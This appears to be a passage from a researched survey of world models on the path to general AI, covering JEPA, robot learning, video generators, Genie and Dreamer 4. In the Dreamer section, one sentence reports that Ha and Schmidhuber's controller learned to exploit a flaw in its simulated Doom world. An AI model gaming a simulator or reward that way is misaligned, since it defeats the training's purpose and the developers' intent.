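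Two preprints from LeCun's circle examined such models in late May 2026. Tech Times reports that one gives a formal proof about what a JEPA can learn, with guarantees that depend heavily on how developers train it, and that the other describes tests in which current world models proved brittle. The two results are compatible because the proof is about an ideally trained network, and a particular network may not meet its conditions.

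### What would have happened otherwise

*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that a model trained on ordinary recordings cannot, on its own, answer counterfactual questions, such as whether the broken glass would have survived if the arm had stopped a centimetre earlier. This is true however accurate the model is and however much data it has.

For example, suppose luck is a number u, spread evenly between 0 and 1. Action A always scores u. Action B also scores u in one possible world, but scores 1 − u in another. Recordings from the two worlds look identical, because each action's scores are spread evenly in both. But if A has just scored 0.9, B would have scored 0.9 in the first world and 0.1 in the second. Someone could tell the worlds apart only by trying both actions with the same luck, but in reality they can try only one.

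The paper's remedy is to assume something about physics. If the action and the disturbance act as separate forces over a short time, changing the action shifts the result by nearly the same amount whatever the disturbance was. The estimate is then

ẑ(a′) = z_next + μ(z, a′) − μ(z, a)

Here z is the representation before the action, a is the action taken, a′ is the alternative, z_next is the representation of what actually followed, and μ is the world model's prediction. Suppose the model predicts that a boat will move 10 metres east if it steers east and 10 metres north if it steers north. The boat steers east and moves 10 metres east, but a hidden current also carries it 3 metres south. The formula replaces the eastward movement with the northward one and keeps the effect of the current, so the estimate for steering north is 7 metres north of the starting point.

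Without further training, this correction let the model explain 86–96 per cent of the variation in the true alternative outcomes on four simulated systems, up from 38–46 per cent. In 35–69 per cent of cases, it also found, after the event, the action that would have reached the goal, compared with 14–23 per cent for a planner that had a perfect simulator but didn't know the actual outcome. The correction's advantage over the planner therefore comes from knowing the actual outcome, not from a better model of the world.

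The method breaks down at sudden contacts, such as a glass hitting the floor, and when the disturbance scales the action, as a worn motor does. The results are not really evidence for LeCun's view of pixels, because one of the image encoders in the experiments was originally trained to reconstruct pixels. The paper calls the combination of encoder and predictor a JEPA because the predictor works on representations.

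### How far this is from general AI

V-JEPA 2 trained on clips of at most 16 seconds, and it gets worse at predicting what a cook will do when it has to look more than one second ahead. To have it pick up and place a cup, the researchers had to supply two intermediate pictures as well as the final one, and the program switched from one to the next after a fixed number of steps. The task took 18 steps, or nearly five minutes of planning.

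Longer tasks are hard because each prediction builds on the one before, so errors accumulate, and because the number of possible plans grows exponentially. With ten options per step, 18 steps allow 10^18 plans. H-JEPA, a preprint of October 2026 by Wancong Zhang, LeCun and three colleagues, tries to solve this by stacking several JEPAs in levels, an idea from LeCun's 2022 paper. As *Meta, l'IA che prevede il mondo* (2026) explains, the higher levels predict further ahead. The top level plans towards the final goal, and its predictions become intermediate goals for the level below. If this works on real robots, people would no longer need to supply the intermediate pictures.

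These models are also small, with between 15 million and a little over a billion parameters, while GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020. They could improve with size, but there is little evidence of how much. Enlarging V-JEPA 2's encoder from 300 million parameters to a billion added about 1.5 points on the recognition tests.

The absence of language may be the most serious limit. A picture can show where a cup should go but can't convey an instruction such as "tidy up, but leave the glass that was a wedding present". Assran and colleagues connected their encoder to a language model, and the combination scored 84.0 on PerceptionTest, a set of questions about videos. This was the best result at its size of eight billion parameters. Training on video without text had evidently produced representations that a language model could use. But the language model processed the questions and wrote the answers,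 so the result supports combining the two more than it supports LeCun's prediction that people will abandon language models. None of these experiments tested the JEPA part on mathematics, programming or any other task that is not about a physical scene.

### What AMI Labs has published

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to found AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion in March 2026. Much of the work above does not come from AMI Labs. V-JEPA 2 is Meta's, and LeWorldModel, which LeCun co-wrote, lists universities, the Mila institute and Samsung as affiliations. French Tech Journal (2026) notes that H-JEPA differs in that all five authors identify themselves as AMI researchers. Most earlier papers by members of the team had ties to their previous employers.

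AMI has disclosed little about what it is building. *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), ClawBeat's summary of a TechCrunch article, reports that Michael Rabbat, AMI's vice-president for world models, said in September that the company was in a "research and building phase". AMI has explored manufacturing, biomedicine and software for doctors with partners, but has not said which will come first. Rabbat later wrote in an email that the company had no plans to announce products or a timetable, according to Cadena 3's *Las empresas de modelos mundiales mantienen secretos sobre sus innovaciones tecnológicas*.

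## 2022 onwards: learning from robots

LeCun wants machines to learn mainly by watching, but several robotics companies think machines must also act. A video of a hand gripping a glass does not record how hard the fingers press or show which other grips would have dropped the glass. In their view, a machine has to learn such things by trying movements and sensing the results.

The start-up Generalist takes the claim furthest. Its *GEN-1* (2026), which introduces the company's robot controller of that name, states the belief that machines can make sense of the knowledge on Wikipedia only by experiencing the physical world. The company says it is working towards "physical AGI". Its *Beyond World Models* (2026) connects that phrase with robots that quickly and reliably carry out whole categories of unfamiliar tasks, with no training data for them. A system could meet that standard without being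 able to prove a theorem, so "physical AGI" differs from general AI as defined here.

Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), at the San Francisco company Physical Intelligence, say in *π0* that language models know physical interaction only from descriptions, and that AI will need data from robots to become as versatile in the physical world as people are. Few people would dispute this for tasks such as folding laundry, but it leaves open whether training on robot data also improves other abilities, such as algebra. Other companies, such as Ambi Robotics (parcel sorting) and Waymo (driverless taxis), build robots for one kind of work.

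Some of the best evidence that movement matters for thought comes from animals. Certain cells in a rat's brain fire when the rat is at a particular place. Pezzulo and colleagues describe an experiment in which rats held down a lever while a tone changed and released it at a target pitch. Some of the same cells fired at particular pitches, and Pezzulo and colleagues infer that brains reuse navigation circuits for more abstract things. Unlike evolution, though, AI developers don't have to start with something that moves.

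### One year against 100,000

Collecting data from robots' actions is slow. Goldberg (2025) estimated in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a current vision-language model. The largest reported set of teleoperated robot data amounted to about one year. At that rate, robots would need 100,000 years to catch up.

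Someone reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would read about 131 million words a year, or 13 trillion in 100,000 years. That is roughly 17 trillion tokens, about half of what Alibaba used to train Qwen3.

Some collections now contain much more than a year of data. IBM's *The data gap that's holding back robotics* reports that the data company Scale AI gathered more than 100,000 hours of robotics data within a year. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (2025) gives 270,000 hours for GEN-0, the predecessor of GEN-1. These are the companies' own figures. The table converts them to years of 8,766 hours.

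| Collection | Hours | Years | What it records |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | About 10,000 | 1.1 | Robots under remote control |
| Scale AI | Over 100,000 | 11 | Real-world robotics data |
| Ambi Robotics | About 193,000 | 22 | Robots sorting parcels |
| GEN-0 | 270,000 | 31 | People wearing recording devices |
| GEN-1 | Over 500,000 | 57 | People wearing recording devices |
| Text and images for a vision-language model | About 877 million | 100,000 | Reading and viewing time |

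Generalist said in November 2025 that robotics was no longer limited by data, and that it was adding more than 10,000 hours of data a week. Its total grew by at least 230,000 hours over the next five months, or a little over 10,000 a week. At 10,000 hours a week, reaching 877 million hours would take about 1,700 years.

Goldberg's comparison assumes that a robot needs as many years of data as a language model, but nobody knows whether it does. Hours, like LeCun's bytes, also do not measure how much there is to learn, since the ten-thousandth recording of a towel being folded probably adds very little. The gap in useful variety may be larger or smaller than the gap in hours.

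The Robot Report contrasts Goldberg's view with that of Elon Musk of Tesla and Jensen Huang of NVIDIA, who expect humanoid robots to perform surgery or work as butlers within a few years. Goldberg accepts that large amounts of data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, but he disagrees with Musk and Huang about how soon.

### Where more data could come from

Teleoperation supplies exactly the data that a robot controller needs, but it takes a lot of labour. According to Generalist, operators also work slowly because they cannot feel what the robot touches or see it well, and because the signal is delayed, so the robot learns slow movements.

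A cheaper option is to record people using a robot's hand without the rest of the robot. Generalist has people wear pincers with sensors, which the press report *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* calls "data hands". Wearers can peel potatoes or thread bolts at close to normal speed, and they can feel what they are doing. The recordings show where the pincers went but contain no commands for a robot's motors, and a person can reach around a door in ways that a robot arm can't. Each robot therefore needs some practice data of its own.

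Training robots in simulation costs little and doesn't damage equipment. Goldberg says it works well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips, but is notoriously unreliable for handling objects. Handling objects depends on friction, how surfaces bend and exactly where things touch, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. OpenAI dealt with this problem in its 2019 robot hand by training it in many varied simulations, though only with one object.

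Video of people is by far the largest source. Goldberg estimates that YouTube alone holds about 35,000 years of video. Much of it shows people cooking or folding laundry, but recovering the exact path of each finger from two-dimensional video is so hard that he does not expect a solution in the foreseeable future. First-person video from a head-mounted camera is easier to use because the hands are close and software can estimate their positions, but it still does not record the forces they apply.

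Goldberg prefers to collect data from robots that already do commercial work, since they earn money at the same time. In four years, Ambi's machines gathered 22 years of data from sorting more than 100 million parcels. But most working robots do one narrow job, and this approach can't collect data on more varied work until robots can already do it. Goldberg would use conventional engineering to make robots reliable enough to sell, then extend them to related skills, such as from sorting parcels to stacking them. He co-founded Ambi, so he has a stake in this approach.

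### How an instruction becomes a movement

In early systems such as Google's SayCan (2022), a language model could only choose from a fixed list of skills. Feng and colleagues say this made it hard to adapt to new robots and places. A vision-language-action model does not need such a list because it produces the robot's movements itself.

Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *RT-2*, did this at Google DeepMind by treating movements as text. They took PaLM-E and PaLI-X, another image-and-text model, and trained both further to control a robot arm. If the instruction is to pick up a glass, the process is as follows:

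1. The camera takes a picture, and the program asks the model what action the robot should take to pick up the glass.
2. The model answers with eight numbers, such as "1 128 124 136 121 158 111 255".
3. The first number indicates whether to end the task. The next three give the gripper's movement in each direction, the three after that its rotation, and the last how far to open it.
4. The robot makes this small movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the process repeats.

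Each number after the first is one of 256 steps. If sideways movement could range from 5 centimetres left to 5 centimetres right, each step would be about 0.4 millimetres, and 128 would mean almost no movement.

RT-2 is still trained by next-token prediction. The recordings came from 13 robots that people had used in an office kitchen over 17 months. Brohan and colleagues mixed them with the original web data so that the model would not lose what it had learned from that data. The largest version, with 55 billion parameters, ran on remote servers and chose one to three actions a second, which is probably too slow to react to a glass falling from a table.

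Black and colleagues' π0 produces 50 actions at a time, which is one second of movement at its top speed of 50 actions a second. It combines a three-billion-parameter image-and-text model with a new 300-million-parameter network called the action expert. Its inputs are two or three camera images, the instruction and the robot's joint angles. Each action is a list of 18 numbers, enough to control two arms, two grippers, a wheeled base and a torso that moves up and down. For simpler robots, zeros fill the unused places, so different kinds of robot can share one network.

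The numbers in π0's actions are continuous rather than divided into steps, and the model produces them by a method called flow matching. In training, the program takes a recorded block of actions A and a block of random noise ε, and mixes them:

A_τ = τA + (1 − τ)ε

τ ranges from 0, where the mixture is all noise, to 1, where it is all action. The network receives the mixture along with the images and the instruction, and learns to predict A − ε, the change from the noise to the action. To control a robot, it starts with fresh noise and takes ten steps, each time adding a tenth of its latest prediction.

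Suppose one number in the block should be 6 and the noise is −2. The network should then predict 6 − (−2) = 8, and ten steps of 0.8 lead from −2 to 6. The noise is useful because there is often more than one good movement. If a robot can reach around a glass on either side, a network that learned the average movement would knock the glass over. With flow matching, the starting noise determines which side the robot takes.

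### What the web added to RT-2

RT-2 succeeded about nine times in ten on tasks from its training, as did RT-1, Google's earlier controller, which was not built on an image-and-text model. RT-2 did better than RT-1 when the objects, backgrounds or rooms were unfamiliar.

| Model | Parameters | Starting point and further training | Success in unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 | 35 million | No image-and-text model; robot data | 32% |
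| RT-2 | 5 billion | Untrained | 9% |
| RT-2 | 5 billion | Pretrained; robot data only | 42% |
| RT-2 | 5 billion | Pretrained; robot and web data | 44% |
| RT-2 | 55 billion | Pretrained; robot data only | 52% |
| RT-2 | 55 billion | Pretrained; robot and web data | 63% |

The jump from 9 to 44 per cent exaggerates the value of pretraining, because a model with five billion parameters is far too large to train on this amount of robot data alone. RT-1, which is less than a hundredth of the size, scored 32 per cent, so the rise from 32 to 44 per cent is a fairer estimate of the gain. The larger model adds to this gain, but it is only practical because the web has enough data to train it.

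Brohan and colleagues also tested both models on instructions involving ideas absent from the robot recordings, such as moving a can to a picture of Taylor Swift or a banana to the sum of two plus one. The best version of RT-2 succeeded 60 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for RT-1. In informal trials, RT-2 could also pick out the bag about to fall off a table.

Web data did not teach RT-2 any new movements. The robot could not fold a towel or wipe with one, and it was poor at grasping things by the handle. In another set-up, it moved correctly to a pen but then pushed it so that it rolled off the table. RT-2 had learned from the web which object an instruction meant, but it depended on the robot recordings for how to move. This supports Black and colleagues' narrower claim.

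### More robots, more homes, more data

Open X-Embodiment (2023) pooled recordings of 22 kinds of robot from many laboratories. Google DeepMind trained a version of RT-2 on part of this collection and tested it on one robot, using skills that appeared only in another robot's recordings. It succeeded about three times as often as the original RT-2, so data from one robot can improve the performance of another with a different body.

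Robots seem to learn more from varied demonstrations than from repeated ones. In 2024 Fanqi Lin and colleagues at Tsinghua University collected more than 40,000 demonstrations with handheld grippers. Success with new objects in new places rose roughly as a power law in the number of objects and places in the training data, while extra demonstrations of the same objects in the same places soon stopped helping. In one afternoon, four people collected enough data for a robot to succeed about 90 per cent of the time at two tasks in places it had never been.

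Physical Intelligence tested its model π0.5 on longer tasks in April 2025. A robot running the model tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, working for ten minutes or more at a time. Only about 400 hours of the training data came from mobile robots. The rest came from other robots, web images and text, and spoken instructions. After training in about a hundred places, the model did nearly as well in a new home as a version trained there. It still made mistakes with unfamiliar drawer handles and cupboards.

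Physical Intelligence ran those tests itself, but it has published the parameters of π0 and π0.5 so others can test the models. In 2025, a group at the University of Pennsylvania ran more than 300 trials with a public version of π0, which on average got roughly 40 per cent of the way through a task. That is impressive for a robot in an unfamiliar laboratory but far too low for a product.

In December 2025 Physical Intelligence examined whether robots can learn from first-person video of people. The researchers treated the tracked positions of a person's hands as robot actions. In one test, the robot recordings showed eggs going into cartons, and only the human video showed people sorting them by colour. The video did little for models that had trained on few kinds of robots and scenes, but it nearly doubled performance on four such tests for a model with the full variety of π0.5's training.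 Robot data may therefore be most valuable for enabling models to learn from the much larger supply of human video, although the study was small and comes from a company that would benefit if this were true.

All the systems described so far imitate people. π*0.6, which Physical Intelligence announced in November 2025, also learns from its own practice. A second network estimates from the camera images how close the robot is to finishing. The training program labels an action as good if it brings the robot closer to finishing than expected. The controller trains on both good and bad actions with their labels, and the user then prompts it to produce good ones. Physical Intelligence reported that this more than doubled the work completed per hour on some of the hardest tasks, such as making espresso, and roughly halved the failures.

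### Scaling laws and company claims

Generalist reports the largest test of whether more data helps. It trained versions of GEN-0 on different amounts of data, trained each further on 16 sets of tasks, and measured how well they predicted the next action. The error followed

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

where D is the number of recorded movements in pretraining, and D_c and α are constants fitted for each set of tasks. If α were 0.1, ten times more data would reduce the error by about 21 per cent. Unlike the scaling law for text, this formula has no term for error that remains with unlimited data. It cannot hold forever, because people do not fold the same shirt in exactly the same way twice.

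Lower prediction error does not guarantee that a robot succeeds, so the company also compared the models on real robots, without telling the evaluators which model was which. More pretraining raised the success rate. Models with one billion parameters stopped improving as the data grew, while those with six and seven billion kept improving. The company calls this the first demonstration of scaling laws in robotics, though the Tsinghua group had published a power law a year earlier, on a much smaller scale.

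Generalist reports that GEN-1 succeeds 99 per cent of the time at servicing robot vacuums, folding boxes and packing phones. GEN-0 averaged 64 per cent on these tasks, and a version without pretraining averaged 19 per cent. Each result took about an hour of robot data. The company changed its training methods as well as adding data, so the gain from 64 to 99 per cent does not measure the effect of scale alone. It says some other tasks did not reach this level.

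The company's next model, GEN-1.5, can attempt a simple, short task after being given a recording a few seconds long. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* compares this to people's ability to pick up a skill from one example. The model succeeded 59 per cent of the time on average across ten tasks, and 83 per cent after brief further training on five minutes of data per task. eWeek's *Watch Once, Learn Fast* points out that the model does not keep a skill it picks up from a single example, because its parameters do not change. GPT-3 could similarly translate a word after a few examples without any change to its parameters.

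No outside group has confirmed the figures for GEN-0, GEN-1 or GEN-1.5, and humanoid.guide's *Generalist unveils GEN-1.5 for one shot physical learning* says the same of GEN-1.5. Physical Intelligence's claims for π0.7, its 2026 model, also rest on its own tests. The company says π0.7 can fold laundry with a robot for which it had no laundry-folding training data, and can operate an espresso machine about as well as models trained specifically for that task by trial and error.

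At a conference in August 2026, the founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree called poor generalization the biggest bottleneck in the field, according to 文汇报's *李飞飞、杨立昆纷纷入局，AI“下一个必争之地”会诞生人类智能吗？* (2026).

### How far "robotics-first" describes these systems

Nearly all of these controllers start from a model already trained on web data. RT-2 starts from PaLI-X or PaLM-E, π0 from Google's PaliGemma, and some newer controllers from a video generator. The companies can fairly be called "robotics-first" in their spending, but most of their models learn from robot data last.

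Robot controllers might, in principle, eventually do without the web model. Black and colleagues compared π0 with a smaller controller that had no web pretraining, and π0 was much better at following detailed instructions. But π0 also had seven times as many parameters, and they acknowledge that they could not separate the effect of pretraining from that of size.

GEN-1 is the main exception, because about 99 per cent of its parameters started untrained. Generalist, the company that developed it, calls pretraining on images and text a "crutch" for developers who lack physical data. But its own pretraining data contains no robots either, only recordings of people. The people chose every movement, so GEN-1's pretraining is passive by Pezzulo and colleagues' definition. If GEN-1's results hold up, they show that a robot can learn a lot from recordings before it acts, which would weaken the claim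 that no recording can replace acting. π*0.6 is better evidence for that claim, because practice improved it beyond what imitation had achieved.

The claim about Wikipedia remains untested. RT-2 used knowledge from the web to control a robot, but none of these experiments measured transfer the other way, for example whether physical data makes a model better at answering science questions. One test would be to train two copies of a language model further, one on recordings of physical work and the other on the same amount of additional text, and give both the same written exam.

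## 2024 onwards: generating video and playable worlds

Recording robots is slow, but the web already holds an enormous amount of video. LeCun wants machines to learn from video without generating it. Other developers train models to generate video, and some of them think a model can do this well only if it has learned how the world works.

In February 2024, OpenAI announced Sora, which turned a written description into up to a minute of video. In its technical report, OpenAI called video generators "world simulators" and described scaling them up as a promising path to general-purpose simulators of the physical world. As evidence, it cited behaviour that nobody had programmed, such as objects keeping their shape as the camera moved around them and a man leaving a bite mark in a burger. The videos also improved greatly when OpenAI used 4 and then 32 times as much computing for training. OpenAI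 acknowledged failures, including glass that did not shatter properly.

Google DeepMind gives a different reason for building such models. In *Genie 3*, Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) call them "a key stepping stone on the path to AGI" because other AI systems can practise inside the worlds they generate. On this view, those worlds must behave enough like the real one for the practice to be useful, but the model generating them does not have to be intelligent itself.

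### How a video generator works

Eight seconds of 720p video at 24 frames a second contain about 530 million colour values. Developers therefore first train a network to compress video into a much smaller latent representation, and a decoder to turn that back into pictures. Most "pixel predictors" actually predict this compressed representation. Training penalizes differences between the original and the reconstructed video, so the representation, unlike a JEPA's, has to keep most of what is visible.

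A second network, the diffusion model, learns to turn random noise into these compressed videos, much as π0 turns noise into robot movements, but guided by a written description. This typically takes several dozen steps. If the description is "a glass falls off a table", the early steps roughly settle where the table stands and which way the glass falls, and the late steps add reflections.

Sora refines all the frames of a clip together, but a playable model has to generate frames in order, because later frames depend on keys the player has not yet pressed.

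### Whether a harder task prevents shortcuts

In the white paper by Kataoka and colleagues, Robert Geirhos of Google DeepMind explains why generating video might teach a model about the world. Neural networks tend to learn the easiest solution that works. A network that only labels photographs can answer "cow" whenever it detects grass, but one that generates the scene must get the cow, the grass, the lighting and the shadows right, because training penalizes errors in any of them. Geirhos concludes that large generative models trained on web video are the way to achieve visual intelligence, by which he means the ability to solve any visual task without being trained for it. That goal is narrower than general AI, since it does not include tasks such as proving a theorem or drafting a contract.

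LeCun considers most of this detail unpredictable and thinks learning to generate it wastes a network's capacity. After OpenAI announced Sora, he added that realistic videos are poor evidence of understanding. A generator succeeds if it produces any one of many plausible videos, whereas a prediction has to match what happens in a particular scene. For example, a video of a glass bouncing can look realistic even if the real glass would have broken.

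Both men could be partly right, because wasteful training may still teach a model a great deal. Yuki Asano, another contributor to the white paper, separately objects that today's video models learn from footage that people have already collected, cut up and shuffled, and then stop learning. He wants a system that learns continuously from what it sees, as a baby does, and thinks a bigger video model would not be enough. His idea is still a proposal, and there is no working system to compare with the video models.

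### The blue ball that became a square

In November 2024 Bingyi Kang and colleagues, mostly at ByteDance, tested whether video generators learn physical laws. They trained diffusion models on up to three million clips from a simulated world of coloured shapes, where they could calculate the correct outcome exactly.

In the simplest test, a ball moves at constant speed. The model receives three frames, enough to show the speed, and generates the rest. When the ball's size and speed were within the range of the training clips, the errors were small, and more data and larger models reduced them. Outside that range the errors were more than ten times as large, and neither more data nor larger models helped much.

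The researchers also trained models only on slow and fast balls. Given a ball of medium speed, these models tended to speed it up or slow it down towards a speed they had seen. A model that had learned that speed stays constant would not do this. The models seemed instead to copy the most similar training example, with colour mattering most to similarity, then size, speed and shape. A model trained on red balls and blue squares turned a blue ball into a blue square.

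This is the kind of shortcut that Geirhos expected generation to prevent. The simplicity of the clips may partly explain it, since copying the nearest example works well when all the examples are alike. Another experiment used scenes of several objects falling and colliding, and tested the model on new combinations of familiar objects. When the researchers increased the number of scene types in training from 6 to 60, the share of videos that people judged physically wrong fell from 67 to 10 per cent. Varied web video might therefore teach a model to handle most everyday scenes without teaching it a physical law that holds at speeds it has never seen.

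### Looking real and being right

Physics-IQ, a test that Geirhos and four colleagues published in January 2025, compares generated video with footage of real events. The researchers filmed 66 scenes involving solids, liquids, light, heat and magnets. A model receives the beginning of a scene and generates the next five seconds, and software measures whether things move in the right places, at the right times and by the right amount. The researchers filmed every scene twice because real events, such as splashes, never repeat exactly. A score of 100 means that the generated video matches a recording as closely as the two recordings match each other.

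None of the models reached 30, and Sora scored about 10. The researchers also asked a multimodal language model to pick out the generated video from pairs of real and generated ones, and Sora's videos were the hardest to detect. Sora thus produced the most realistic-looking videos but was the worst at predicting what would happen, although it was at a disadvantage because it started from a single frame, while the best model received several seconds of video.

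Scores have since risen a good deal. Inc. Russia's news page (2026) reports that Odyssey-3, a model from the company Odyssey, averaged 63.37 points over four runs on Physics-IQ Verified, a later version of the benchmark. Odyssey has advertised a score of 66.1, but that came from a single run, and the rules require four for a record. In that run, the company generated eight videos for each scene and used a selection method to choose one. Odyssey trained the model on web video, game recordings with key presses and physically realistic simulations, so the improvement does not show how much a model can learn from web video alone. The score also does not show whether Odyssey-3 could handle a ball moving faster than any in its training data.

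### Tasks that Veo 3 was not trained for

The evidence for Geirhos's view is stronger on how many kinds of task one video model can do. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Google's video generator Veo 3 a picture and a written instruction and had it generate eight seconds of video. They analysed 18,384 videos. For 62 tasks they judged the results by eye, with twelve attempts at each, and for another seven they measured performance.

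To find the edges in a photograph, for example, Veo 3 had to turn every edge into a black outline while the objects faded away. It scored 0.77, compared with 0.90 for the best specialised system. When it had to mark separate objects in flat colours, it scored 0.74 on a green background but 0.66 on a white one, possibly because so much footage uses green screens. Veo 3's scores are all the best of ten attempts.

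The best-known result comes from prompting Veo 3 to solve mazes by sliding a red circle along a white path to a green circle without crossing a wall. It solved 78 per cent of five-by-five mazes at least once in ten attempts, compared with 14 per cent for Veo 2, which came out about half a year earlier. This measure is lenient, since a model with only a 14 per cent chance of success on each attempt would also score 78 per cent. Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than Veo 3 on small mazes presented as text, but worse on nine-by-nine ones, and it generally struggled with pictures of mazes. Wiedemer and colleagues compare Veo's frames to the written steps that language models use to work through a problem.

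A language model may also contribute to these results. Google's software uses one to rewrite each prompt before Veo receives it, and Wiedemer and colleagues think this model probably solved the Sudoku puzzles. They found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably solve the mazes from the picture alone, so the video generator more likely solved those. Veo's performance also depends heavily on how the prompt is worded. On a task that involved completing a symmetrical pattern, results from the best and worst wordings differed by 40 to 64 percentage points.

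Video generators can also fail by changing the maze. *Reasoning via Video* (2025) scores models on maze fidelity as well as on obeying the rules. On one type of maze, OpenAI's Sora 2 scored 97.2 for fidelity, while the fast version of Veo 3.1 scored 22.5.

### From a film to a game

To turn a video model into a world that someone can play, developers need to know which action led to each frame, and web video rarely records that. DeepMind's first Genie, from February 2024, inferred the actions from the pictures. It learned from 30,000 hours of people playing two-dimensional platform games, as follows:

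1. One network, the encoder, receives the frames so far and the next frame, and chooses one of eight codes.
2. Another network receives only the earlier frames and the code, and has to redraw the next frame.
3. Training adjusts both networks to make the redrawn frame more accurate.

Eight codes are too few to describe a picture, so the encoder has to use them for whatever matters most about the next frame and can't be predicted from the earlier ones. In a platform game, that is mainly what the player did. A separate, larger network then learns to predict each frame from the earlier frames and the code. During play, a person, rather than the encoder, chooses one of the eight codes. The codes have no labels such as "jump", so the player has to try them to learn what they do.

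This works less well when the player's actions aren't the only cause of unpredictable changes in the video. In a film of a kitchen, a code might represent a camera movement, or a glass falling, which nobody can control by pressing a button.

| Model | Announced | Resolution | Speed | How long a world stays consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genie | February 2024 | 160 by 90 pixels | About 1 frame a second | Memory of 16 frames |
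| Genie 2 | December 2024 | 360p | Not real time | Mostly 10 to 20 seconds |
| Genie 3 | August 2025 | 720p | 24 frames a second | A few minutes |
| Genie 4 | October 2026 | 720p, with sound | 24 frames a second | A few minutes |

Genie 3 generates each frame from a description of the world, the user's actions and the frames before it. It stores no map, but if a user turns away from a building and back again, the trees beside it are still there because the model can refer to earlier frames. Parker-Holder and Fruchter say this visual memory extends back about a minute. Small errors accumulate from frame to frame, so a long, consistent world is harder to generate than a finished clip of the same length.

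Genie 4 adds speech and other sounds, and users can change the scene by typing as they explore. Duration has improved less. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model* says a scene stays consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as in Genie 3. However, Google's *Genie 4 is now available* recommends the older model to subscribers who want longer sessions, of up to three minutes. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* warns that details and whole objects can still shift over time.

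The same page describes an experiment in which the language model Gemini 4 Argon plans a robot's task and sends the steps to Genie 4 as captions. Because the order of events comes from Gemini, a sensible sequence is not evidence that the video model has learned cause and effect.

### Diamonds from recordings

Agents can already learn a difficult task in a generated world, at least when that world imitates one game. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced Dreamer 4, an agent that learned to find diamonds in Minecraft without playing the game during training. To find diamonds, a player must gather wood, make a series of tools and dig deep underground, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

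According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024, since updated), Dreamer 4's training data were 2,500 hours of people playing, with their key presses and mouse movements. Dreamer 4 learned from them in three stages. First, a diffusion model learned to predict the next frame from the earlier frames and the player's action. Hafner and colleagues then trained the network further to imitate what the players did in each task and to predict rewards, such as for collecting a log. Finally, the agent practised by reinforcement learning inside the predicted game.

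The model had to be fast as well as accurate, because practice requires many frames. It generates each frame in four steps, where a typical diffusion model might need 64, and runs in real time on one graphics processor. Hafner and colleagues also add a little noise to the earlier frames, so that small flaws in one prediction affect the next one less.

Ha and Schmidhuber's controller learned to exploit a flaw in its predicted version of Doom. Dreamer 4's training penalizes it for departing too far from how people play, which probably makes such exploits less likely.

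In the real game, Dreamer 4 obtained a diamond in 0.7 per cent of attempts and made an iron pickaxe, the tool needed to mine diamonds, in 29 per cent. Experienced players can find diamonds in about 20 minutes. The result is still notable because OpenAI's earlier system VPT did worse when trained only on recordings, even with 100 times as much data. An earlier Dreamer, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), found diamonds without any human recordings, but it practised for up to 100 million steps in the game itself. A robot trained that way would have to make its mistakes with real objects.

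When Hafner and colleagues supplied recorded actions for only 100 hours of the video, the model's predictions responded to actions nearly as well as when they supplied all of them. If this also holds outside Minecraft, developers could combine a small set of recorded actions with a lot of ordinary web video. Minecraft is an easy test, though, because its world consists of blocks that follow the same rules everywhere.

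### Storing the scene in three dimensions

World Labs deals with consistency by giving its models explicit information about space. *Atlas* (2026) introduced a model that the company pretrained from scratch on text, images, video and 3D data. World Labs gave a few partners access in September and released the model with developer tools on 12 November. By then the chip-maker AMD had agreed to buy the company for $8.2 billion.

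Like Genie 3, Atlas uses diffusion and builds on what it has already generated, but every picture Atlas receives has a position in space, and the user specifies where the camera should go next. The model can therefore use geometry to relate a new view to earlier ones. From a few reference pictures, it can generate a minute of video at 1440p. It can also output the scene as depth maps or a cloud of points, which other software can measure and store, so a table stays in the same place however long the user looks away.

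In one of the company's examples, Atlas generates an aerial view from a photograph of a garden. The garden is accurate, but the model has made up the rest. With a second photograph it also gets the neighbouring cottage right, and with a third, the main house. The invented buildings look as real as the others, so a robot relying on the picture could not tell which ones were accurate.

World Labs reports that Atlas reconstructs scenes better than models built only for that purpose. Diario TI's *World Labs presenta Atlas, un modelo de IA* points out that these are the company's own comparisons. In the camera-control test, Atlas received the exact camera path, while the competing models received a text description because they could not take the path as input.

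Geometry is less useful for predicting how objects will move than for locating them. A perfect 3D model of a glass on the edge of a table leaves out the glass's weight and the friction beneath it. To predict whether the glass will fall, a developer has to add those to a physics engine or train a model on moving scenes. Atlas takes video as input, and World Labs uses it to build simulations for robots, but reconstructing a recorded movement is easier than predicting a new one.

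### PAN 2: predicting a state, then drawing it

The Institute of Foundation Models at MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, tries to combine abstract prediction with generated video. The first version of its model PAN, from November 2025, used two networks. A language model that could also process images took the current scene and an action described in words, such as "push the glass to the left", and predicted a latent representation of what would follow. A video diffusion model then turned that representation into frames.

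The institute launched PAN 2 on 11 November 2026. WAM (2026), the Emirati state news agency, reports that PAN 2 uses the same general architecture, which predicts a change in an internal representation and then reconstructs what a camera would show. Developers can therefore check its predictions against real footage. Reconstruction also avoids the representation collapse that can occur in a JEPA, because the video model could not reconstruct different videos from identical representations. However, PAN 2 has to generate visual detail, which LeCun considers wasteful.

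Eric Xing, the university's president, argues that text cannot teach practical skills, just as nobody learns to swim from theory alone. The comparison supports practice more than it supports video, since nobody learns to swim by watching films of swimmers either. For PAN 2 to provide that practice, skills learned inside its predictions would have to carry over to the real world. The institute has published the video model's parameters and the training code, so other researchers can test whether they do.

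## 2024 onwards: learning from trial and error

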